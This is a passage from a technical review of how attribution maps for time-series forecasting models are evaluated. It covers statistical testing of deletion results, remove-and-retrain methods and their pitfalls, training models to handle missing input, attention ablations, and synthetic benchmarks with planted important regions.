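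Their alternative rule, STD, stops overwriting once the variable differs by more than one standard deviation from its value at the chosen point. STD-BAL works the same way but fixes the total number of overwritten values. WinIT ranked first under all three rules, but the order of the gradient methods and the other removal methods changed. Controls should therefore match the number of values that the test alters, which may differ from the number that the map highlights.

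### Statistical design

Some windows react strongly to any mask, so each highlighted region should be compared with controls from its own window. For a single window, the analyst can count how many of m control regions changed the forecast at least as much as the highlighted one. If b of them did, the permutation p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

If 2 of 99 controls have an effect at least as large as the highlighted region's, p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. The added 1 counts the highlighted region itself, so p can never be lower than 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of controls. In the hourly example with 38 control positions, the minimum is 1/39 ≈ 0.026, and drawing the same positions repeatedly would not lower it.

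The p-value calculation assumes that, if the map were uninformative, the highlighted region would be as likely as any control to have the largest effect. Poor matching breaks this assumption. If the highlighted region is recent and the controls are old, a p-value of 0.01 may show only that recent values affect the forecast more than old ones. The assumption also fails if occlusion produced the map and the test uses the same regions and replacement values. The highlighted region then has the largest effect by definition, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the map.

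To test a map across many windows, the analyst can draw one matched control per window and average the differences

Dᵢ = |change from the highlighted region| − |change from the control|.

If the map is uninformative, swapping the labels "highlighted" and "control" in any window should only reverse the sign of Dᵢ. Repeating the calculation with randomly swapped labels shows how large an average difference could arise by chance.

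In a weekly dataset like the influenza one, consecutive 36-week windows share 35 weeks of input, and their 12-week forecasts share 11 weeks of outcomes. Treating these overlapping windows as independent would make the p-value much too small. If the correlation between differences were 0.9 for neighbouring windows, 0.81 for windows two weeks apart, and so on, 200 windows would provide about as much information as 11 independent ones.

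One solution is to swap labels for whole blocks of consecutive windows. Blocks of 48 weeks cover the combined length of the input and the forecast, although windows on either side of a boundary still overlap. A test period of 200 weekly windows contains only four full blocks, so there are only 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign the labels. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is then 1/16, or about 0.06, however large the effect. More series or a longer test period would help, but more windows from the same weeks would not. *TimeLitmus* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine time series with descriptions of events, similarly resamples complete pairs and linked groups instead of individual records.

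The Newey–West estimator offers another way to allow for overlap. It estimates the variance of the average difference as

(1/N) × [γ₀ + 2 Σₖ₌₁^q (1 − k/(q + 1)) γₖ],

where N is the number of windows and γₖ is the covariance between differences k windows apart. Hashemi and colleagues use it with q = 11 to compare their influenza model's errors with those of three rivals. Their model won in all ten training runs against each rival, but after the correction only one of the three comparisons was significant (p = 0.025), while the others had p-values of 0.106 and 0.142. For a deletion test, q = 11 may be too small because the inputs overlap for up to 35 weeks. They do not name the test behind their masking p-values or say whether it allows for overlap, so the figure of 2.06 × 10⁻⁷ deserves little weight.

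Claims about a type of forecaster or an attribution method, rather than one trained network, require several training runs, each with its own attribution map and controls. Ten runs evaluated on the same 200 windows are not 2,000 independent observations, because all ten runs are tested on the same weeks. The analyst should average within each run, report how results vary between runs, and deal with the overlap between windows separately.

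Kechyn avoids overlapping windows in the grocery study by calculating one result for each of 30 series. The deletion curve for the attribution order exceeded the curve for random order by an average of 0.217 (p = 2.9 × 10⁻⁵). Redrawing the background data used for the attribution scores five times gave averages between 0.216 and 0.263. These repetitions all used the same trained forecaster, so they don't show whether the result would hold after retraining. Random order was the only control, so recency could account for some of the advantage.

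Testing many regions or horizon steps creates false positives. With 10 regions and 24 horizon steps, about 12 of the 240 tests would fall below p = 0.05 by chance if no region had a special effect. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by 240, but a permutation test would then need at least 4,799 controls to reach that threshold, far more than most windows contain.

Hashemi and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when they compare forecasters in different phases of an epidemic. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The analyst sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/M, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. For p-values of 0.005, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three pass. If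 the analyst instead divided 0.05 by four and used that limit for every p-value, only 0.005 would pass.

A single test can cover the whole horizon when the claim is only that a region affects some part of the forecast. The analyst divides each change by the typical change at that horizon step, then compares the largest scaled change for the highlighted region with the largest for each control. This accounts for the correlation between neighbouring horizon steps without a separate correction.

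Studies should report the size of the difference with every p-value. In the influenza study, masking the most-attended weeks in the Numerical→Text direction gave p = 0.0126, but it raised the error by only 0.015 more than masking random weeks did, about 1.4% of the model's average error.

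## Retraining the forecaster or training it to accept missing input

Masking a window can produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data. One solution is to train a new model on masked windows. Another is to train the model, before the test begins, to handle gaps. Both approaches change the model, so they can change what the test measures.

### Remove and retrain

RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced for image classifiers, trains new models for every attribution method it evaluates. Adapted to a forecaster, the procedure is:

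1. Train a forecaster and compute an attribution map for every window in the training and test sets.
2. In each window, replace the highest-scored share t of the input values with the channel's mean. Leave the future values alone.
3. Train a new forecaster on the altered windows, from random starting weights.
4. Measure its error on the altered test windows.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times to average out differences between training runs.
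6. Repeat the procedure for other values of t, for the other attribution methods and for a random ranking.

The better the map, the faster the error should rise with t.

Hooker and colleagues argue for retraining mainly on the basis of an experiment with random masks. Replacing a random 90% of the inputs in ImageNet photographs cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a classifier trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% therefore held enough information to recognise most images, but the original network couldn't use it. Under ROAR, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, although all three had seemed to work without retraining.

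Retraining takes a lot of computation, which Hama and colleagues call the method's obvious downside. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in total. A forecaster with a separate map for each of 24 horizon steps would require even more computation, because each map would need its own altered datasets and networks.

### An example with 16 features

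Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which four are informative:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, y = 1 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise.

Here z is the signal, η and ε are noise, and a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four numbers in a are nonzero, so only four features contain the signal, but all 16 contain the noise η.

Hooker and colleagues fitted a least-squares model and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that contain no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone, at t = 75%. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a good score to a useless ranking.

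However, the original model does use those 12 features. They reveal η, which the model can then subtract from the four features that contain the signal, so the least-squares solution gives them nonzero weights. A version with three features shows the difference:

x₁ = z/10 + η, x₂ = z/10 + 2η, x₃ = η.

A model could recover the signal z by computing 10(x₁ − x₃). Setting x₃ to its mean of zero changes the output to z + 10η, which is mostly noise. A new model trained without x₃ can still recover z exactly by computing 10(2x₁ − x₂). The deletion test correctly shows that the original model depends on x₃, even though ROAR correctly shows that a new model can do without it.

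ROAR therefore measures whether the removed inputs held information about the outcome that a new model can't recover from the rest, not whether the original model used them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one the maps describe, and that accuracy may not fall when inputs are redundant. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. To detect groups of redundant inputs, they test several values of t and look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

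### What a new forecaster can recover

Autocorrelation makes the two questions very different for forecasts. Suppose neighbouring values in a series have a correlation of 0.95, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step. If values are measured from the series mean, the best forecast of the next value is 0.95 times the last value, and the older values add nothing. The table gives the mean squared error, as a share of the series' variance, when the analyst replaces values with the mean.

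| Values removed | Original forecaster | Retrained forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The last value | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| The last 10 values | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The original forecaster uses only the last value, and removing it raises the error tenfold. A new forecaster trained without that value learns to use the second-to-last value instead, so the error only about doubles. In this kind of series, retraining without the last value can never more than double the error, however heavily the original forecaster relied on it.

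Seasonality has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster predicts electricity demand at 6 p.m. by averaging the last seven 6 p.m. values, and demand varies independently from evening to evening around a steady level, with variance v. The forecast's mean squared error is v + v/7. A new forecaster trained without one of those evenings averages the other six, and its mean squared error is v + v/6, only 2% higher. In the original forecaster, changing a value of 55 megawatts to zero lowers the forecast by 7.9 megawatts.

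A flat ROAR curve is therefore weak evidence against a forecaster's attribution map, since the map may have correctly marked values that the forecaster uses but a retrained model can replace with other inputs. A steep curve shows that the region held information about the future that was hard to find elsewhere in the window. This helps when deciding which sensors to keep, but a map could produce a steep curve by marking informative inputs even if it misrepresents which inputs the forecaster uses.

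### Information in the shape of the mask

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that a retrained model can infer the answer from the mask itself. In their example, a classifier decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution map highlights the object, which ROAR then blanks out. The retrained classifier can still answer correctly every time by locating the blank patch, so ROAR scores the map poorly.

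They separate this leak from the information in the remaining pixels:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′),

where I is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the altered image. The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. On the right, the first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure, and the second is the information in the mask. The third is what the mask would still add for someone who had already seen the altered image. If the mask is plainly visible in the image, this third term is zero and nothing offsets the leak.

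The same could happen in a forecast of when tomorrow's demand will peak. If a map highlights yesterday's peak and the test replaces it with a constant, the position of the flat stretch still indicates when that peak occurred. The new forecaster could therefore predict the time of tomorrow's peak accurately without the highlighted values.

Rong and colleagues' alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills the removed pixels by linear interpolation with added noise, which makes the mask harder to detect. With this fill, skipping the retraining did not significantly change their results and saved up to 99% of the computation. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, say that ROAD works only for images because its fill relies on their properties. Smooth time series share one of those properties, since their neighbouring values are similar. But a straight line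 across a missing day would erase the daily cycle and reveal the mask, and a gap at the end of the lookback window has no later value to interpolate towards.

Park and colleagues also object that ROAR's results depend on how the data are represented. An analyst can describe a daily cycle by 24 hourly values or by the height and timing of a single wave. Both descriptions contain the same information, but removing one hourly value barely affects the cycle, while removing the wave's height erases it. Their method shifts each input along the direction of its attribution scores, uses a diffusion model to make the result realistic, and then retrains the predictive model. They tested it on images and tabular data, not on forecasts.

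### Smoother maps score better

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2026), Song, Cha and Seo show that a map can get a better ROAR score by losing information about the model. Their argument uses the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Blurring an attribution map without using the model therefore can't make the map more informative about that model, and any improvement in the score must come from something else.

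They prove that this can happen with two random binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a label that always equals x₁. Half of the maps give x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of 1, and the other half do the reverse, depending on which input the model or explainer favours. ROAR removes the higher-scored input, so half of the time x₁ remains and reveals the label. Replacing both scores with their sum, which is always 3, and then subtracting a tiny amount from x₂'s score makes every map identical, so the maps contain no information about the model. But ROAR now always removes x₁, so accuracy drops to chance, which counts as the best possible score.

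Song and colleagues then tested the effect on image classifiers by applying two simple filters to the maps, a Gaussian blur and a filter that replaces each score with the highest one nearby. For each filter and test, they made 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. The blur improved the ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the other filter in 74. For ROAD, the counts were 78 and 76, so hiding the mask did not solve this problem.

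This is likely because smoother maps remove connected blocks. A classifier retrained on bird photographs reached 71.0% accuracy with a random 50% of pixels removed, but 28.2% with one random rectangle of the same area removed. Among unfiltered maps, the roughness of the mask alone explained 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy.

Forecasting tests are probably vulnerable to the same bias. In the autocorrelation example, suppose a map highlights the last value and nine scattered older ones, but not the second-to-last. Smoothing might turn this into a block of the last 10 values. Deleting the block instead of the scattered values would raise the retrained forecaster's error from 0.19 to 0.68 of the variance, so the smoothed map would look far better, even though the original forecaster uses only the last value. A deletion test on the original forecaster would give both maps the same score.

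Song and colleagues recommend reporting the roughness of each map next to its ROAR score, rather than abandoning ROAR. For a forecaster, the recency baseline and length-matched controls described earlier would also help.

### Fine-tuning on random masks

It takes less compute to train one model that handles many different gaps and use it to test every map. Park and colleagues describe an early version, Eval-X, which trains a separate evaluation model with each pixel masked at random half of the time. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, instead fine-tune the original classifier on inputs with random parts missing. The masks don't depend on any attribution map, so they can't leak information from one into the training.

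The test itself also limits how much it removes. If fine-tuning removed up to a share β of the N inputs, and the map highlights s inputs, the deletion test removes a random selection of at most

min(αs, βN)

of them, where α is a chosen share of the highlighted region. With 1,000 inputs and β = 10%, it never removes more than 100, however large the region is. The retention test removes a random selection of the other inputs under the same limit.

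To check whether this ranks maps correctly, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to Integrated Gradients maps, assuming that noisier maps are worse. They then measured how closely each test reproduced that order. The time-series experiments used recurrent classifiers, not forecasters. The table shows the results for a small dataset of boiler faults, with 20 channels and 36 time steps. The figures are absolute rank correlations, so 1 is perfect.

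| Test | Deletion | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the retention test but made no difference to the deletion test, which already worked. The improvement makes sense because an ordinary retention test replaces most of the input when the highlighted region is small. On the other time-series dataset, recordings of human activity from 17 sensors, all four tests ranked the maps perfectly by this measure.

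If the cap β is 10%, the retention test leaves at least 90% of the window in place, so a good score can't show that the highlighted region is sufficient on its own. The test also runs on the fine-tuned copy, which may have learned to rely on different inputs than the original forecaster does.

For forecasts, the pattern of missing time steps matters as well as their number. Suppose fine-tuning removes a random 10% of 400 time steps, and the test then removes half of a highlighted stretch of 40. The test removes only 20 steps, well below the 40 removed in fine-tuning. But random removal would take about four steps from such a stretch and almost never 20, so the altered window is still unfamiliar to the forecaster. Fine-tuning it on whole missing blocks, at least as long as the regions under test, would prepare it better.

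### A load forecaster trained with missing days

Fine-tuning a copy is unnecessary if the forecaster in use was trained with missing input from the start. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) built such a model, SHAPformer, in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*. It predicts the next 168 hours of electricity load from the past 168 hours of load and from calendar and weather data.

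SHAPformer needs no replacement values because it removes inputs through its attention mechanism. A transformer turns a score aᵢ for each item into a weight,

wᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ).

Setting an item's score aᵢ to minus infinity makes exp(aᵢ) zero, so the item gets no weight and later layers receive nothing from it. The other weights increase so that they still sum to 100%. If four items each have a weight of 25% and the model drops one, the others rise to 33.3%.

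During training, each past day and each additional variable has a 50% chance of being absent, so the training examples include long gaps. Any given three consecutive days are all missing in one example out of eight, and all seven days of past load in one out of 128. But the masks on past load always cover whole days, so a test that removed only the evening peak would create a kind of gap that doesn't occur in training. Masking a day's load also hides that day's weather and calendar values from the forecaster. Hertel and colleagues assume this has a negligible effect.

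On load data from a grid operator in southern Germany, SHAPformer had a root mean squared error of 265.9 megawatts, compared with 263.1 for an ordinary transformer and 652.3 for repeating the previous week. SHAPformer took about 13 times as long to train as the ordinary transformer, but it computed Shapley values for a forecast in 0.60 seconds. The Permutation Explainer, a common method that estimates them by replacing inputs with randomly sampled values, took 484 seconds on the ordinary transformer.

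Past load was the most important input in SHAPformer's explanations, but it had a much smaller role in the ordinary transformer's, where the hour and the weekday mattered more. Hertel and colleagues suggest that training with gaps teaches a model to use any of several correlated inputs, which spreads the credit among them. That is plausible, but the two models' explanations also came from different methods. Applying the Permutation Explainer to SHAPformer would show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

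Hertel and colleagues claim that SHAPformer's explanations are true to both the model and the data. On synthetic data, its importance scores were close to those computed from the process that generated the series, although its score for the month was too low. This result supports the claim about the data. The explanations describe SHAPformer, so a grid operator using the ordinary transformer could not rely on them, even though the two models forecast almost equally well.

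Some time-series foundation models, including t0-alpha, Chronos-2 and TiRex, also accept missing values, but they may not have been trained on gaps as long as the ones a deletion test creates. For example, if a model's training hid stretches of 128 time points, a missing day of hourly data (24 points) is within that length, but two missing weeks (336 points) are not. Before using this feature for a deletion test, an analyst should check how long the gaps in training were, whether they occurred at the end of the window, and whether the model computes its normalization from the visible values only.

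### Replacing attention and retraining

Retraining can also test a part of the network instead of a part of the input. Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, replaced the learned attention weights in transformer forecasters with simple alternatives. PatchTST, one of these forecasters, divides the series into patches of consecutive time steps and uses attention to mix information between them. The alternatives were to let each patch attend only to itself, to set all attention to zero, and to give every patch equal weight. These are the mean squared errors for forecasts of 96 steps:

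| Dataset | Learned attention | Each patch attends to itself | Zero | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.404 | 0.381 | 0.384 | 0.392 |
| ETTh2 | 0.306 | 0.290 | 0.291 | 0.295 |
| ETTm1 | 0.304 | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.300 |
| ETTm2 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| Weather | 0.162 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.154 |

The simple alternatives matched or beat learned attention in almost every case. Liang and colleagues evidently trained each version separately, since they report the spread across training runs with different random seeds for each type of attention. Like ROAR, this experiment therefore shows what a newly trained model can do without. PatchTST can forecast these series well without learned attention, but a network trained with it might still depend on it.

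In a second experiment that addresses that possibility, Liang and colleagues gradually replaced a trained model's attention weights with noise or equal weights, without retraining it. The error barely changed, even when nothing remained of the original weights. Similar disturbances to the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately, greatly increased the error. The method can detect attention that matters, because giving a trained image classifier equal attention weights cut its accuracy from 89.8% to 33.4%.

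The finding does not hold for every forecaster. For Timer, a time-series foundation model, removing attention raised the error on electricity data from 0.133 to 0.154, but using equal weights raised it only to 0.135. This suggests that Timer's accuracy depends on mixing information between patches but hardly on which patches it favors. The results for Lag-Llama, another foundation model, varied widely between datasets. Letting each patch attend only to itself raised its error on exchange rates from 0.015 to 0.115, while using equal weights lowered its error on airline passenger numbers from 0.118 to 0.069. The paper's results for iTransformer are identical to those for PatchTST, presumably by mistake, so they add no evidence.

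These results are a strong reason not to read PatchTST's attention maps as maps of important inputs. The architecture is another reason, because the final layer combines the representations of all patches directly. A patch can therefore affect the forecast even if no other patch attends to it, and an attention map does not show this direct effect.

However, both experiments measured average error, and individual forecasts can change without affecting the average much. To check the attention map for one forecast, an analyst can give all patches equal attention weight in the trained model and measure how much that forecast changes. If it hardly changes, the differences between the weights in the map had little effect on it.

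## Series and models in which the important region is known

When deleting a highlighted region barely changes a forecast, the attribution map may be wrong, or the test may have missed a real dependence. Synthetic data can help by providing a known answer to check against. Researchers can plant a predictive region in artificial series and train a model on them, or they can write the model themselves. They can be certain which inputs the model uses only if they wrote it.

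The shop's forecaster is a written model whose formula contains only the sales of days 2 and 8, so a map that highlights the weekend is wrong regardless of the sales data. Planting an important region in the data establishes less, because it determines only how the target depends on the data, and a trained network may predict the target differently. If the planted region is a bump of six equal values, the network can measure the bump's height from just one value. It may also find a shortcut that the designers overlooked.

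A model can sometimes forecast best by using inputs outside the planted region. Suppose a simulation sets day 9's sales equal to the underlying demand on day 2, and demand was the same on days 1 and 3. If recorded sales on each day differ from demand by independent random amounts, averaging the three days cuts the variance of the error to a third of what it would be using day 2 alone. The designers would mark only day 2, but a well-trained network would use all three days, so a faithful map would highlight all three. Inputs without any signal can also help a model cancel noise, as 12 of the 16 features did in Hooker and colleagues' example.

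### Planted drivers in a forecasting benchmark

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) is an early benchmark that later studies build on, though it tested classifiers. Crabbé and van der Schaar cite it as evidence that general-purpose attribution methods are poor at identifying the important inputs of recurrent networks. They suggest that these methods perform poorly because they treat each time step as a separate input and ignore the order. They also take two difficult cases from the benchmark, one where only a few variables matter and one where only a few time steps do.

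In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues built a planted benchmark for forecasting to test IB-Forecast, their forecaster that masks its own input. Each window has 96 past steps and 24 future steps in four channels, and they split the windows into sets of 4,000, 1,000 and 1,000. They generate the values as follows:

past value = level + scale × (cycle + background + driver + noise)

future value = level + scale × (cycle + effect of the driver + noise)

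The cycle repeats every 24 steps. The background is a mixture of waves that appears only in the past, so it is irrelevant to the future. Each channel has a 50% chance of containing a driver, and the answer key marks only the driver's time steps. The driver is a six-step bump in the pulse series and a 24-step ramp in the trend series. The decoy series contain a pulse and a weaker, noisier copy of it elsewhere in the same channel. The copy helps predict the future, though less well than the pulse, and the answer key leaves it out.

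Zheng and colleagues shifted every planted pattern to average zero, so a window's mean carries no information about the driver. They conclude that the same is true of the normalization statistics in general, but the standard deviation does carry some information. A rectangular six-step bump of height 5 adds about 1.5 to the variance before scaling, and the random scale only partly masks this increase.

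The maps were scored on 256 test windows. The first three columns below give the probability that a randomly chosen planted value scores higher than a randomly chosen other value, so random scoring would give 0.5. The last two columns give precision (the share of highlighted values that were planted) and recall (the share of planted values that were highlighted), each averaged over all thresholds. The maps for PatchDecomp and the Temporal Fusion Transformer explain those models' own forecasts, and the other maps explain IB-Forecast's.

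| Attribution | Pulse | Decoy | Trend | Pulse: precision | Pulse: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's mask | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.471 | 0.791 |
| Occlusion | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 | 0.711 | 0.568 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.637 | 0.611 | 0.230 |
| Plain gradient | 0.846 | 0.769 | 0.602 | 0.409 | 0.272 |
| Dynamask | 0.814 | 0.760 | 0.559 | 0.310 | 0.366 |
| Random | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.031 | 0.492 |
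| PatchDecomp | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 | 0.755 | 0.618 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.549 | 0.493 | 0.515 | 0.193 | 0.180 |

The mask was best at ranking the planted values on all three kinds of series, although its lead over occlusion was small on the pulse series. TIMING scored close to chance, but this time Zheng and colleagues ran it only with its default settings, which they say do not suit a 96-step window.

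The recall figures are weaker evidence than they appear for Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the mask finds most of the planted region and the other methods find only fragments. Recall averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1 equals the average score inside the region, so random scores get about 0.5, more than twice as much as Integrated Gradients, and a map that gives every input a score of 1 gets a perfect result. Precision favored occlusion over the mask, which tended to highlight extra patches around each pulse. In a run without the cycle component, 95.5% of the mask's weight fell outside the planted region, and even with the component, 68% did.

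The decoy results depend on the trained model as well as on the map. When Zheng and colleagues weakened the training penalty on information passing through the mask, the mask's score on the decoy series fell to between 0.09 and 0.36. They conclude that the model was then selecting the decoy. If so, a mask that scored 0.09 against the planted pulses could still describe that model faithfully. But to score that low, the mask must also have ranked the pulses below most of the background. On average, the pulses and the decoys each cover 12 of a window's 384 values, so ranking every decoy above every pulse would lower the score by only about 0.03.

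The same problem affects the comparison with PatchDecomp, whose score fell from 0.900 on the pulse series to 0.815 on the decoy series. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to its forecaster using the decoy. If so, PatchDecomp's map lost points against the answer key for correctly showing what its forecaster uses. PatchDecomp also forecast the pulse series with about half of IB-Forecast's squared error (0.16 against 0.30), evidently because it used more of the window.

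On the trend series, the answer key marks more time steps than a model needs. The future depends on how far the ramp rises, which a model can calculate from the ramp's first and last values if there is no noise. Zheng and colleagues give this as the reason every method's recall fell on this series. A faithful attribution map for a forecaster that used only those two values would miss 22 of the 24 marked steps.

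Kim and Park planted blocks of related variables over a stretch of time. They measured recovery by dividing the number of values in both the planted and highlighted regions by the number in either. Their method, which assigns Shapley values to blocks, averaged 0.403, compared with 0.324 for the next best method. If the two regions are the same size, at 0.403 the highlighted region contains about 57% of the planted values. They caution that the test may favor their method because the planted blocks have the same form as the units it scores.

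### A price effect added to sales data

Researchers can also plant an effect in real data. Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, did this with daily sales from Walmart stores. They forecast 70 series, one for each department in each store, with AutoGluon, which combines many forecasting models. Different parts of such an ensemble need different explanation methods, so they trained a simpler model, LightGBM, to imitate the ensemble's forecasts. They then explained this surrogate, which is made of decision trees, with SHAP values.

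To test the explanations, they added an artificial price column and changed the sales to match. In their example, a price rise from $10 to $11 lowers an item's sales from 102 to 92. They then retrained the surrogate on the altered data and found a correlation of 0.961 between the SHAP values for price and the planted effects.

That result concerns the retrained LightGBM surrogate, and does not show that AutoGluon's ensemble responds to price in the same way or that the original surrogate's explanations are correct for other inputs. Zhao and Ma also found that the surrogate's forecasts closely matched the ensemble's, though less so on series that are hard to predict. But two models can make similar forecasts while relying on different inputs. A direct test would retrain the ensemble on the altered sales, change the price while keeping the ensemble fixed, and compare the change in its forecast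 with the surrogate's SHAP values.

SHAP values can also correlate highly with the planted effects and still have the wrong scale. If the planted effects were −10, 0 and +5 and the SHAP values were −5, 0 and +2.5, the correlation would be 1, although every SHAP value would be half what it should be. Zhao and Ma acknowledge that the scales differ in their results and attribute this to how they constructed the planted effects. They also point out that the test covers the main effect of a single feature and may miss interactions. Because price is a separate column, the test provides little evidence about whether a map can highlight the right stretch of past sales.

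They suggest optionally multiplying all of the surrogate's SHAP values by the same factor so that they add up to the ensemble's forecast. If the surrogate predicts 2 units above the baseline and the ensemble predicts 4, every value doubles. They concede that this rescaling has no theoretical support. It corrects the total but gives no new information about which inputs the ensemble used.

### Models written by hand

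Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid the uncertainty about training by testing Dynamask on regressors they wrote themselves. The input has 50 variables over 50 time steps, and the model returns one number per step:

f(x)ₜ = Σ x²ₜ,ᵢ over the chosen variables i, if t is a chosen time step, and 0 otherwise.

In the rare-feature version, only five variables matter, during about half of the time steps. In the rare-time version, only five consecutive time steps matter, for about half of the variables. In both versions, the model uses a known set of about 5% of the 2,500 inputs.

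Crabbé and van der Schaar repeated each experiment ten times. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and sampled Shapley values had a precision of 0.99 or 1.00 in both the rare-feature and rare-time versions, but a recall of only 0.14. Dynamask had a precision of 0.99 and identified a much larger share of the important inputs, with a recall of 0.58 for rare features and 0.68 for rare times.

The formula suggests that the three other methods' low recall instead results from how recall is calculated. With zero as the replacement value, these methods all give an input x a score of x², which is exactly what it adds to the output. Inputs of 1 and 3 therefore score 1 and 9. Before calculating recall, Crabbé and van der Schaar rescale each map so that its highest score is 1, which changes these two scores to 0.11 and 1. Recall is then the average score inside the true region, as in Zheng and colleagues'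 benchmark. For 125 values from a normal distribution, the average square is only about 0.13 times the largest, so a perfect map of the contributions would get a recall close to the 0.14 that these methods achieved.

The low recall therefore does not mean that the methods missed 86% of the region. Their near-perfect precision means that they gave almost no weight to inputs outside it. Dynamask pushes scores towards 0 or 1, which makes the region easier to see on a heatmap but hides that some inputs contribute nine times as much as others. Testing on a model written as an explicit formula reveals this, because the correct contributions can be calculated from the formula.

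Crabbé and van der Schaar then trained a recurrent classifier on State series like those used to test FIT, in which a hidden state determines which of three variables influences the label. FIT had ranked first in the earlier test, which marked a variable as important only when the state changed. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead marked one variable as important at every step. FIT's precision was then 0.44, the second lowest of nine methods, and Dynamask's was the highest at 0.88.

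A map that always marked the third variable might have done about as well as Dynamask. According to the published transition probabilities, the hidden state takes one particular value 90% of the time, whatever its previous value. If the experiment used these probabilities, this map would have had a precision of 0.90. It would also have ranked an important input above an unimportant one about 92.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 93% for Dynamask. The classifier could also have learned to rely on the third variable alone. Benchmarks with planted important regions therefore need trivial baselines, as deletion tests do.

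Success on a hand-written model such as a sum of squares does not show that an attribution method works on a deep network with many interactions. The sum-of-squares model also does not test delayed effects, because its output at each step depends only on inputs from that step. A better hand-written model for testing forecast attributions would use different lags at different horizon steps. For example, the forecast h days ahead, for h from 1 to 7, could be 0.7 times sales on the same weekday of the last week plus 0.3 times sales on the latest day. The correct attribution map for each step would then follow from the formula.

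Designers can also ensure that some inputs don't affect a trained network's forecast by leaving them disconnected. If a network receives only days 2 and 8, and the normalization doesn't use any other days, then no other day can affect the forecast. Any nonzero score for another day is therefore an error, although the relative importance of days 2 and 8 remains unknown.

### Deletion scores and planted labels that disagree

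If a network uses the region planted in a series and the deletion test works, deletion scores should agree with how well attributions match that region. Baer and colleagues tested this on synthetic series in June 2025, after finding on real data that deletion scores can depend heavily on the predicted class. All their models were classifiers.

Each series has 150 time steps of random noise with one pattern added at a random position. The pattern is a constant shift in level, a smooth pulse, a sine wave or a rising ramp. In four of the eight datasets, the two classes differ in the pattern's strength (an amplitude of 1 or 2 over 60 steps), and in the other four they differ in its length (30 or 60 steps at an amplitude of 2). Each dataset has 1,000 training, 300 validation and 300 test series.

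Baer and colleagues trained ResNet and InceptionTime on each dataset. Accuracy was at least 90% in every case but one, InceptionTime on pulses of different strengths, where it was 72%. They then made maps with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, and scored each map in two ways. The localization score measures how well the map separates the pattern's time steps from the rest:

localization = (A − p)/(1 − p),

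where A is the area under the precision-recall curve and p is the share of the series that the pattern covers. Zero is chance level and 1 is perfect. The deletion score is the same degradation score as in their earlier study, with zeros or random noise as the replacement. They deleted as many time steps as the pattern contained.

Averaged over networks and methods, localization was better for the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets. The deletion score was better for the weaker or shorter pattern in six of the eight. Within each class, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291.

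The sine waves of different strengths show how large the disagreement can be. Each cell below gives the result for the weak wave, then the strong one, when inputs are replaced with zeros.

| Classifier and method | Localization: weak / strong | Deletion score: weak / strong |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, gradient | 0.219 / 0.357 | 0.511 / 0.043 |
| ResNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.170 / 0.262 | 0.778 / −0.067 |
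| ResNet, occlusion | 0.308 / 0.681 | 0.561 / 0.231 |
| InceptionTime, gradient | 0.139 / 0.573 | 0.371 / 0.453 |
| InceptionTime, Integrated Gradients | 0.256 / 0.645 | 0.537 / 0.415 |
| InceptionTime, occlusion | 0.219 / 0.681 | 0.417 / 0.428 |

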